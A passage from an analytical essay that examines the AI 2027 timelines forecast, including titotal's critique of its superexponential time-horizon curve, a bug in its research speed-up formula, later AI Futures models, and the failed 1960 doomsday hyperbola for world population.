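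| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Companies' lead over their own public releases | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

The 15 minutes is METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months as a compromise between METR's 7 months since 2019, its 3.5 months since 2024, and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified, another coding benchmark. This is much shorter than the long-run doubling time. titotal objected that they had estimated the current doubling time and then applied it to years ahead, although the recent speed-up might be temporary.

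The forecasters also had to choose how likely each curve shape was. Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth and 45% to superexponential growth, while Jurkovic gave 50% to exponential and 40% to superexponential. Both gave the remaining 10% to growth in which each doubling takes longer than the last.

### A curve that becomes infinite in 45 months

Lifland and Jurkovic's superexponential rule is that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They state it in one sentence of a table and give no equation, so titotal derived one.

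Let T₀ be the length of the first doubling and α the fraction by which each doubling shortens, here 0.1. The first doubling takes T₀, the second takes (1 − α)T₀, the third takes (1 − α)²T₀, and so on. The time t for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

t = T₀ × [1 − (1 − α)^n] / α.

Rearranging gives (1 − α)^n = 1 − αt/T₀, and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − αt/T₀) / ln(1 − α).

After n doublings the horizon is 2^n times its starting value H₀, so

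H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α)).

For α = 0.1 the exponent is about −6.58. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the curve is

H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58),

where t is in months. At 4.5 months this gives 30 minutes, as it should. At 45 months the expression in brackets reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite. The curve is therefore a hyperbola.

The singularity comes at T₀/α, whatever the value of H₀. Here that is 45 months after April 2025, around the start of 2029. When titotal used the formula to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number. The simulation never reaches the singularity, because each run stops when the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. titotal accepts that a formula can work over a limited range even if it breaks down later, but found no good reason to choose this one.

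The simulation varied T₀ but kept α at exactly 10% in every superexponential run. The next table shows how much α matters, using a 4.5-month first doubling, Lifland's threshold of 10 working years and no speed-up from AI-assisted research:

| Reduction per doubling (α) | Horizon reaches 10 working years | Horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 73 months | Never |
| 5% | 51 months | 90 months |
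| 10% | 37 months | 45 months |
| 15% | 28 months | 30 months |
| 20% | 22 months | 22.5 months |

In a May 2025 update, Lifland added uncertainty about α, and the median moved by only one month. A range centred near 10% adds both faster and slower runs, so the median stays roughly where it was. The value of α still matters, because moving the centre from 10% to 5% would delay the superexponential runs in the table by 14 months.

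titotal also objected that the starting horizon had no uncertainty, although METR's error bars are wide. In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, written in late 2025, the forecasters say that adding some would have had little effect. That is right for the horizon itself, but the date attached to it can matter more when someone checks the forecast. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. Counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February, that implies a doubling time of about 7 months, in line with the long-run trend. Counting from the forecast's publication in April, as the simulation does, it implies a faster pace. (The response puts this at about 4 months, but the dates it gives work out at about 5.3.)

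### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

A Reddit user called mambo-12345 changed the present time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and kept the other inputs the same. According to titotal, the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder, with a median of 2035.

Starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes adds about 36 doublings. These add more than 13 years to an exponential run with a 4.5-month doubling time, but only about eight months to the 37-month wait in a superexponential run, because the doublings get shorter and the 36th takes about three days. The superexponential runs therefore produce the early peak. The research speed-up and the runs with a short first doubling bring that peak forward from 2029.

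The AI Futures Project replies that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also shift the whole curve to the right, which the test doesn't do. In its view, how quickly the horizon doubles depends on how capable AI already is, not on the date. An AI with a much shorter horizon would be further back on the same curve, where doublings take longer.

This answer is consistent. If the doubling time is 4.5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes and each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the doubling time at 15 nanoseconds must have been about 16 years. The singularity would be 163 years away from the 15-nanosecond point, compared with 45 months from the 15-minute point.

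But the published code treated the two inputs as independent, so it could not make this adjustment. The test also shows that the dates in the superexponential runs depend much less on the present horizon, which METR measured, than on T₀, which the forecasters averaged from conflicting trends, and α, which they simply chose. Peter Johnson, another critic, similarly argued that the shrinking doubling times and the research speed-up together fixed the headline result, and that the model's public summaries should have said so.

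### Why expect the curve to bend?

In April 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic cited the faster pace since 2024 as one of several reasons to expect superexponential growth. titotal replied that a recent speed-up is weak evidence for this particular curve, since it could equally be a temporary bump or the start of a faster exponential. The AI Futures Project now agrees that the recent data are not strong evidence.

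Lifland and Jurkovic also thought that shorter delays between finishing a model and releasing it strengthened the case for acceleration. OpenAI reportedly finished the first stage of GPT-4's training seven months before its release, while the delay for xAI's Grok 3 was about a month. titotal pointed out that this weakens the case, because if delays are shrinking, release dates are closer together than completion dates and make progress look faster than it was. The forecasters withdrew the argument.

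Their third reason was that long tasks differ less from one another than short ones do. In one version, going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. Each step is roughly six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, so the claim matches the 10% rule. titotal doubted that this holds for language models, which learn from examples, because the internet has far more tutorials for short jobs than for year-long ones, but neither side had a measurement.

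The response develops this third argument. A long project requires planning, dividing up the work, noticing mistakes and revising the plan, and these skills are needed at every level of the project. Short tasks depend more on separate pieces of specialist knowledge. Progress in a few general skills could therefore produce many doublings at once. This is plausible, but it doesn't imply a particular value for α.

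The other main argument, from Kwa and colleagues, is that a sufficiently capable AI would have an infinite horizon. In April, Lifland and Jurkovic had mentioned this only in a footnote, where they doubted it. One reason for doubt is that METR counts an AI's successes without comparing them to a person's, and people also fail more often as tasks get longer. If an AI's success rate keeps falling with task length, it may eventually drop below 80%, and the 80% horizon would then be finite. titotal noted that the infinite-horizon argument was the only one for a curve that reaches infinity, and that the forecasters had not endorsed it.

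By the end of the year they had made it their leading argument. The AI Futures Project stresses that an infinite 80% horizon requires only an 80% success rate on the tasks people can do, however long. The response gives a thought experiment with human programmers running at 100 times normal speed. Suppose a programmer has a probability p of completing a task in one attempt. If the fast programmers can make 100 independent attempts in the allotted time and recognize a success, their chance of completing it is

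1 − (1 − p)^100.

This exceeds 80% whenever p is above about 1.6%. With a million attempts, p needs to be only about 1.6 in a million.

The calculation depends heavily on the attempts being independent. A programmer who lacks an idea that the task requires may fail all 100 times for that same reason. AI systems already show this pattern on METR's tasks, where repeated attempts at one task usually all pass or all fail.

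Even if the horizon eventually becomes infinite, the curve could stay almost exponential until shortly before then. The AI Futures Project considers this possible but unlikely, and says it should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. It is much less confident about the curve's exact shape. Lifland tested the 10% rule by first estimating how hard various doublings are, then calculating what his estimates implied. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less effort than the last. Comparing one to four weeks with one to four years implied about 30%. No constant percentage fits both results, but he kept one because he found no similarly simple function that suited his intuitions better.

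### Two curves through eleven points

To see how well the data could determine the curve's shape, titotal fitted two curves, each with three free parameters, to METR's 11 horizons at 80% success. One was the superexponential curve without the research speed-up. The other, which titotal called "quadexp", accelerates more gently and never becomes infinite. The two fit almost equally well, but the first reaches an infinite horizon by 2030, when the second gives a horizon of a few months.

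The fitted superexponential curve has a first doubling of 4.6 months and an α of 8.4%, close to the forecasters' 4.5 months and 10%. METR's data were therefore consistent with the forecasters' rule, but gave no reason to prefer it to the gentler curve.

titotal also drew six futures that someone could defend with these data and a plausible story, and endorsed none of them:

| Story | Horizon of 1.5 months | Horizon of 10 years |
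|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential with research speed-up (Jurkovic's central values) | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration ("quadexp") | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 10 hours | Never | Never |

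The AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique and wrote that it "would have been very at home on our own blog". The project had no evidence that would single out one of the curves.

The mid-2026 dates have since passed. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours at 50% success by METR's standard scoring. The forecasts in the first two rows required a horizon of about 250 hours at 80% success.

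These failures are not strong evidence against the 10% rule itself, because the second row also includes the research speed-up. Without the speed-up, the 10% rule gives a horizon of 78 minutes ten months after the forecast, and an exponential with the same starting values gives 70 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released at about that time, had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, but the uncertainty in that estimate is much larger than the difference between the two curves. The forecasters' 4.5-month doubling time had fit the data well up to that point, but the result could not show whether later doublings would be shorter.

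### The research speed-up

The model's second source of acceleration is AI's contribution to AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic applied it to every run, including the exponential ones.

They measured the distance to a superhuman coder in months of progress at the 2024 pace. As AI covers that distance, a multiplier on the speed of algorithmic research rises from m₀, about 1.1 at the start, to m₁, which is 8.5 in Lifland's central estimate and 5.5 in Jurkovic's. If x is the fraction of the distance covered, the published code calculated

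multiplier = m₀ × (m₁ / m₀)^x.

The model assumed that half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and that AI tools speed up only the algorithmic half. The overall pace is therefore the average of 1 and the multiplier on algorithmic progress. With Lifland's values, the overall pace rises from 1.05 to 4.75 times the 2024 pace. A doubling that would take 4.5 months at the 2024 pace takes 4.3 months at the start and less than one month at the end.

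titotal objected that the "exponential" case is therefore superexponential. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, the version of the forecast posted in April 2025, lists the growth options without mentioning this. The forecasters later added that the labels apply before the effect of AI-assisted research. In the superexponential case the two effects compound, since each doubling needs less progress and the progress also comes faster.

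In the original version of the second method, removing the speed-up delays Lifland's median by about four years.

titotal checked the equation by running it backwards. If AI has been speeding up research gradually, the same equation should give sensible values for the past. For 2022 it gave a pace of about 0.6, which would make progress in 2025 about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. Further back, the multiplier falls towards zero, as if having no AI tools had once brought algorithmic research almost to a halt. To get a multiplier of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025 from this equation, titotal calculated, the final value would have to be only 1.17, which is hardly a speed-up at all.

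The AI Futures Project traced the problem to a bug. Lifland had meant to apply the exponential growth only to the part of the multiplier above 1:

multiplier = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × [(m₁ − 1) / (m₀ − 1)]^x.

In this version, the multiplier can never fall below 1. With Lifland's values, it is 1.87 at the halfway point, compared with 3.06 in the faulty version. Both versions start at 1.1 and end at 8.5, so the error affects only the path between them. Progress that would take 60 months at the 2024 pace, roughly the model's median, takes 31 months in the faulty version and 39 in the intended one. In the full simulation, the correction delayed the median date by nine months.

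The correction also changed which curve fitted the past better. With the bug, the exponential runs extended backwards matched METR's older horizons fairly well, and the superexponential ones matched them badly. Without it, the superexponential runs fitted well and the exponential ones missed the earliest points. The AI Futures Project says the good fit was largely luck, since nobody had checked it before publication. An analyst who chose between the curves by their fit to the past would have reached opposite conclusions from the same METR data, depending on an assumption about research speed.

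The corrected multiplier also roughly agrees with the average of six people's estimates for past models. This is a weak test, because the six included Lifland and other members of the project, and there are no measurements to check the estimates against.

The bug fix does not solve the double counting that Johnson pointed out. Lifland and Jurkovic had used the faster growth in METR's horizons since 2024 as evidence for shrinking doubling times, and then added a research speed-up as well. Lifland replied that the two mechanisms are distinct, and they are, but the same stretch of fast growth cannot be full evidence for both. The later decision to base the case for shrinking doubling times on conceptual arguments avoids much of this problem but leaves that case with little support from data.

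### The graph that did not come from the model

Many readers learned of the forecast from a graph on the AI 2027 website, which showed METR's horizons and a curve rising steeply to a superhuman coder in March 2027. titotal found that the graph left out METR's two earliest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The forecasters said those horizons were too short to be meaningful, but they had included GPT-3.5, whose horizon was 8 seconds compared with 2 seconds for GPT-3. titotal noted that the curve looks worse when the early points are included. The graph also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes, although METR's figure was 15.

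Neither method produced the curve. According to its caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, but the model used 10%. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the curve was only meant to give a rough idea of the model. Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI 2027 author, had nevertheless posted versions of it with new AI results added, as modest evidence for the forecast.

The AI Futures Project apologized and later found that the curve also didn't match its caption. A bug had made each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself. When Lifland plotted actual simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, the published curve was at the edge of their range and showed longer horizons during 2025 than most of them.

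The response argues that this mistake understated the case for short timelines. New AI systems that landed on the published curve would have been above the timelines model's central path, and so would have looked like faster progress than it predicted. The response is right about the direction, but as it acknowledges, such results are mostly evidence about the doubling time. They provide little evidence about whether doublings are getting shorter, which was the disputed part of the forecast.

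The graph also made March 2027 look like the central prediction. When AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's own median for a superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. The project has since noted on its website that 2027 was its most likely single year and that its medians were later.

### What the corrections did to the dates

Lifland revised the first method in May 2025, crediting Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all the changes. He estimated the effect of each one on his median:

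| Change | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
| Account better for diminishing returns to research | 13 months later |
| Make superexponential growth more likely at longer horizons | 5 months later |
| Add uncertainty about software's share of AI progress | 3 months later |
| Add uncertainty about α | 1 month later |
| Raise software's starting share from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier |
| Revise the growth of the research workforce and of computing power | No change |

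Together they moved the median by 18 months, from August 2027 to February 2029. The rows do not add up exactly because each comes from a separate set of 5,000 random runs. The second method's median moved from December 2028 to March 2030.

The largest change, which was separate from METR's trend, was to account for discoveries becoming harder to make. The original model let AI assistance speed up progress but left this out. In the revised model, each further unit of progress requires doubling the total research effort so far.

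The version in the second row gives runs a chance of switching to superexponential growth later, instead of fixing the type of growth at the start. About a quarter of runs are superexponential from the outset, and titotal calculated that around 90% become so eventually. titotal found this odd, because the recent speed-up doesn't support a forecast in which growth is still exponential today. Lifland made the change because he finds the case for shrinking doubling times stronger at longer horizons. That fits the argument about planning skills, but it means the forecaster must also choose when growth becomes superexponential.

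Correcting the research speed-up added the remaining nine months and brought the median to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each for their work. It calls the change substantial but says 30% is still a serious probability and corrections of this size are normal in a young field.

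Lifland's original 80% interval for the first method ran from October 2025 to 2039, which was wide enough to include the new median. This was more cautious than METR's two-year interval for a one-month horizon. The probability for 2027, the figure most relevant to the scenario, was much less stable than the interval and nearly halved because the forecasters changed how they modelled research.

At least one known error remained in the inputs. In December 2025 Lifland added a note that he had miscalculated how long it would take to make a capable AI fast and cheap enough. His original estimate was 6.9 months, which he had cut to 4 for the first method. He wrote that the same reasoning, done correctly, would have given about 8 months from the RE-Bench data or 23 months from Epoch AI's data on falling prices.

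## What is still free in the authors' later models, and are such models worth using?

The AI Futures Project replaced its 2025 timelines model in December of that year and updated the new one in April and August 2026. The new model represents AI research in much more detail and no longer has the errors that critics had found. But the forecasters still use their judgement to decide how quickly doublings of the time horizon get easier and how long the horizon must be to count as arrival. The first choice can move the forecast by up to two decades.

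### A curve over effective compute

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff, will arrive. This is a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder in the earlier 2025 model.

The new model makes time horizons depend on effective compute rather than directly on the date. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. It grows faster when AI helps with research and more slowly when companies run short of chips, money or staff.

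A parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor sets the shape of the curve. It corresponds to the 10% rule in the 2025 model, but applies to effective compute instead of time. If the factor is 1, every doubling of the horizon requires the same increase in the logarithm of effective compute. If the factor is 0.9, each doubling requires an increase 10% smaller than the one before, so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of effective compute.

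The project says that data support only some of the model's parameter values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. In December 2025 Kokotajlo tested the shape of the curve by switching to a pure exponential and keeping his other values. This moved the forecast arrival of the automated coder five years later, to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, the recent pace, the forecast became 2030. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa reports that changing the difficulty factor alone could move the arrival from 2028 to 2049.

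Kokotajlo prefers the superexponential curve for theoretical reasons. He leans against treating the recent speed-up as evidence for it, because other benchmarks sped up too, including ones he would not expect to grow superexponentially. He thinks a temporary surge in spending on reinforcement learning is a more likely cause.

New measurements also explain little of the change from the old model to the new one. With Lifland's central values, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automatic. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did treating the computing power needed for experiments as a limit on research. Revised parameter values added the remaining year, of which 0.6 years came from 80% horizons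 growing more slowly than expected.

The first version of the new model still counted some of AI's help twice. It matched horizons to effective compute as if people alone had produced the recent progress, so it overestimated how much the horizon grows with each increase in effective compute. It then added AI's contribution to research on top. The project corrected this in August 2026.

### The threshold matters less on a steeper curve

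Kokotajlo also doubted that anyone knew which horizon an automated coder would need, and asked whether one month at 80% success would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. The two thresholds in the 2025 model were closer together, with Jurkovic using 1.5 working months and Lifland 10 working years, which is 80 times as long, or 6.3 doublings.

At a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, those 6.3 doublings take 28 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take only about 8 months, because the curve is already steep when it passes the lower threshold. The next table gives the waiting times from the 2025 model's starting horizon of 15 minutes, with a first doubling of 4.5 months and no speed-up from AI-assisted research:

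| Reduction per doubling | 1.5 working months | 10 working years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exponential) | 45 months | 73 months | 28 months |
| 5% | 36 months | 51 months | 15 months |
| 10% | 29 months | 37 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 20 months | 22 months | 2 months |

How much the threshold matters therefore depends on the functional form. Even Kokotajlo's range of one month to 100 years takes only 11 months to cross on the 10% curve, compared with 46 months on the exponential. A forecaster who has settled on a steep curve can reasonably care little about the threshold, but one who is unsure of the curve has to consider both.

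The two choices also affect each other. Kokotajlo noted that if he switched to an exponential, he might also need to change the required horizon, because he would be interpreting horizon lengths differently. A test that changes one parameter and holds the others fixed can therefore give a different forecast from the one that someone who preferred the other curve would make.

### Why the medians moved in April 2026

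The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The changes were partly due to new data from METR, which had revised its task suite and measured Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Partly in response to this data, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

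A rough calculation shows how much each of Kokotajlo's two changes could matter. It starts from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes and leaves out any research speed-up. On an exponential, the shorter doubling time makes the three-year horizon arrive 18 months earlier, and lowering the required horizon to one year moves the date up another 6 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the two changes move the date up by 11 months and 2 months.

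Lowering the required horizon was reasonable if Opus 4.6 was more useful in practice than one would expect from its horizon. But outsiders can't check that judgement, and it let one strong model shorten the forecast twice, by steepening the trend and by lowering the required horizon. If Kokotajlo had fixed the required horizon in advance, new results could have changed the date only through the trend.

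Lifland and Kokotajlo use the same model and the same measurements, but their medians were still two years apart after *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the August update they wrote with Brendan Halstead. When a reader remarked that the two forecasts were not converging, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

### Using something other than the time horizon

In that update, the forecasters called the method's weaknesses "huge". They wrote that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and that people strongly disagree about how superexponential the trend should be. They therefore added two other ways to set the effective compute an automated coder requires. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

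The simplest version of the uplift method has three parameters. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, so the wait is

doubling time × log₂[(required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. That makes 4.2 doublings and a wait of 21 months, which ends in about May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time, within the range of figures that the update mentions, gives:

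| Estimate changed | Wait |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 months |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 months |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 33 months |

As the forecasters claim, the threshold matters much less here than it does for horizons. Most of the uncertainty now comes from the present level of uplift, because a small difference in an uplift close to 1 is a large proportional difference in uplift minus 1. A METR study estimated uplift at between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4.

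The estimates of the doubling time are also weak. Anthropic's surveys suggest that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling time of about two months. However, the AI Futures Project notes in a footnote that the first figure is a median among people chosen for their heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second is a geometric mean. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the second survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then raised it to 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

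The forecasters fit an exponential that relates the leading AI developer's annualized revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, or about tenfold a year. They expect this growth to slow and assume five to seven times a year. They also have to guess how much revenue a company with an automated coder would have.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is only weak evidence, since the same people chose the parameters for each method, and all three draw on the same recent period of fast progress. The forecasters say they may have leaned towards values that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters.

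Kwa had left out time horizons altogether six months earlier. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Kwa's alternative has 8. In it, the fraction f of AI research tasks that AI can automate follows a logistic curve:

f = σ(v × (ln E − ln E₅₀)).

Here E is effective compute, E₅₀ is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises. People concentrate on the remaining tasks, which multiplies the effective supply of human labour by 1/(1 − f). Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032.

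This model deliberately excludes superexponential horizons and full automation, so a forecast of very capable AI in the early 2030s does not depend on either. But it still relies on judgement. Kwa calls its parameter values educated guesses, and under his range for v, going from 50% to 99% automation could take anywhere from a thousandfold to a 240-million-fold increase in effective compute. At the model's initial growth rate of 13-fold a year, those increases would take 2.7 and 7.5 years.

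In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, the date of 99% automation depends most on v and on how quickly software improvements get harder to find. Both would have to be unfavourable to delay that date beyond 2036. From this and other variations, Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. The first exception matters because the model cannot estimate how likely a stall is.

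### How fast has reality followed AI 2027?

AI 2027 made dated predictions, so its authors could check them. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each prediction a pace, where 1 means reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. The overall pace for 2025 was about 0.65.

That figure depends on how the graders average. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders preferred to average by category because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and they did not want those to dominate the result.

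The result also depends on the curve used for comparison. METR's 80% horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the 2025 model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve on the AI 2027 website. The figure for AI's effect on software research was 17%, but one of the graders said in a comment on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of that effect at the start of the scenario.

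By August 2026 the overall pace had risen to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo worked with about 75%. Part of the rise may come from a change in which predictions the graders counted. They had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included one of the worst misses. AI 2027 predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by then, and the best model scored 74.5%. The graders also dropped the late-2025 predictions about computing power, most of which had been on pace, so the net effect is unclear. Readers suggested dropping public awareness of AI too, since it has no bearing on how quickly AI improves. Dropping it would have raised the figure further.

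A pace figure shows whether events are roughly following the scenario, and a very low one would have been strong evidence against the scenario, but the figure cannot show whether the steep part of the curve is coming. Multiplying the pace by 0.75 stretches the scenario over a longer period but keeps its shape, so anyone who converts 75% into a date assumes that the shape is right.

With the 2025 model's 10% rule at 75% speed, the first doubling takes 6 months instead of 4.5. By August 2026, 16 months after publication, this curve gives an 80% horizon of 115 minutes, while an exponential with a constant 6-month doubling time gives 95 minutes. METR could not reliably distinguish the two, yet the first curve reaches 10 working years in spring 2029 and the second in mid-2033.

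"The pace of AI 2027" corresponds to different time horizons in different models. In a run at that pace, the 2025 model predicts an 80% horizon of about three working weeks at the end of 2026. In a run adjusted to match the scenario, the newer model predicts about a year for the same date, which is four doublings longer.

The graders also have to decide how to treat growth in computing power and staff. If progress continues at 65% of the scenario's pace, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in those inputs moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. People who agree about the pace can also disagree about the date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that some forecasters have later dates because they think benchmarks are weaker evidence of progress towards human-level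 AI, not because they expect scores to rise more slowly.

### Is a weak model better than none?

titotal argued that people should not make major decisions on the basis of models like these. In the passages that the AI Futures Project quotes in its reply, titotal asks for "strong conceptual justifications or empirical validation" and finds neither. titotal declined to offer a competing forecast, on the grounds that precise dates would only make people overconfident. The critique recommends plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty, and warns against actions that would turn out badly if the forecast were wrong.

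Lifland answers that nobody can avoid forecasting. Someone who goes to law school, for example, gives up a lot now for a benefit spread over a career. Ignoring AI as too speculative when making that choice means assuming it is far off, and avoiding all major commitments means assuming it may be near. Appealing to "extreme uncertainty" doesn't settle the question, because that could mean an equal chance in each of the next thousand years, which is only 1% per decade, or it could mean taking the much shorter timelines of AI companies' staff somewhat seriously. The project agrees that plans should be robust, but thinks they should also be robust to AI arriving soon.

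The forecasters also say that a published model gives other people something to correct. The 2025 model supports this, because titotal and Johnson found faults in it that nobody could have found in an unexplained guess of "about 2027". Zvi makes a similar point in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* about the test that started from 15 nanoseconds, saying that a good way to improve a model is to push it until it gives an absurd answer and then work out why.

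Zvi thinks titotal applied the standards of physics to a question where they can't be met, and writes that "you don't get to punt the decisions". But he agrees with much of the technical criticism, and accepts that the 2025 model should have treated essentially all its parameters as uncertain. He also thinks that most AI timelines are too confident, and that more uncertainty would make both early and late dates more likely.

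A commentator who works on AI governance accepted titotal's technical points too, but doubted that there is always a plan that works well across different timelines. Someone who expects transformative AI within a few years might go straight into state policy or try to influence the current government, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise. A compromise between the two could work badly in both cases. The commentator also argued that many of the precautions people take, such as saving less for a few years, are easy to reverse, while being unprepared could do serious harm. This is a good argument for modest precautions, but people don't need a model to believe that AI might arrive soon, and that belief is enough to justify them. The commentator concedes that false alarms may do more harm in governance, because they damage the credibility of those who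 raise them.

titotal's objection therefore works better against some uses of the models than others. Correcting the 2025 model cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. A prospective law student would probably treat those two figures much alike, since either is high enough to take into account. A funder who had planned to spend everything by 2027 would not.

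The forecasters don't rely on the model's output alone either. In December 2025 Lifland made its median about a year and a half later, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data, and moved its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. In August Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

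## What became of earlier curves that reached infinity on a fixed date?

The best-known of these curves is a hyperbola that three researchers fitted in 1960 to about two thousand years of world population data. It reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the world has about 8.3 billion people, according to the UN estimate in wallstreet-online's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. The curve failed because people had fewer children as they became richer, which had not yet slowed world population growth in 1960.

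### A curve that ended on a Friday

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Biologists often assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets crowded, which gives a logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may improve its living conditions and grow faster. They let the growth rate rise with a power of the population N:

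(1/N) × dN/dt = a₀ × N^(1/k).

The solution is a hyperbola that becomes infinite at t₀:

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" fitted the curve N = K/(t₀ − t)ᵏ by least squares to 24 estimates of world population, N, from the time of Christ to the 1950s. The best fit had k = 0.990 ± 0.009, K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹ and t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years, with a root-mean-square error of about 7%. With k this close to 1, the population doubles each time half the remaining time until t₀ passes. AI 2027's timelines model used a much gentler hyperbola.

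The three also tested the equation in hindsight. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, each using the evidence available at the time. These tests support the equation less strongly than they appear to, because all three fall in the long period when growth was speeding up. The error of 5.5 years also applies only if the equation stays true.

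Von Foerster did not believe the population would become infinite, according to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960). He used the equation to draw attention to population growth.

### Ahead of schedule while falling behind

The next table compares the curve, evaluated at mid-year, with the population figures in Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

| Decade | Actual growth per year | Growth on the curve | Population at the end of the decade |
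|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 1.82% | 1.39% | 7% above the curve |
| 1960s | 2.02% | 1.62% | 12% above |
| 1970s | 1.86% | 1.93% | 11% above |
| 1980s | 1.81% | 2.40% | 5% above |

Population growth peaked in the 1960s and dropped below the curve's rate in the 1970s. But the population was above the curve by then, and it took about two decades to fall back to it. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1987 note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population was still above the curve that year, although it had been growing more slowly than the curve for more than a decade.

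IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says population growth began to fall behind the curve around 1993. The gap then widened quickly. The curve passed 8.3 billion in 2004 and reached 179 billion a year before it went to infinity. The curve takes 23 years to grow from 4 to 8 billion, but the world took 48.

Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, added the data since 1960 and found that the data no longer supported the model. A defender of the model could still have refitted it. According to the blog post *End of the world in 2026?*, a hyperbola with k at 1.17 that reaches infinity around 2100 also fits reasonably well by eye.

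### The mechanism that changed
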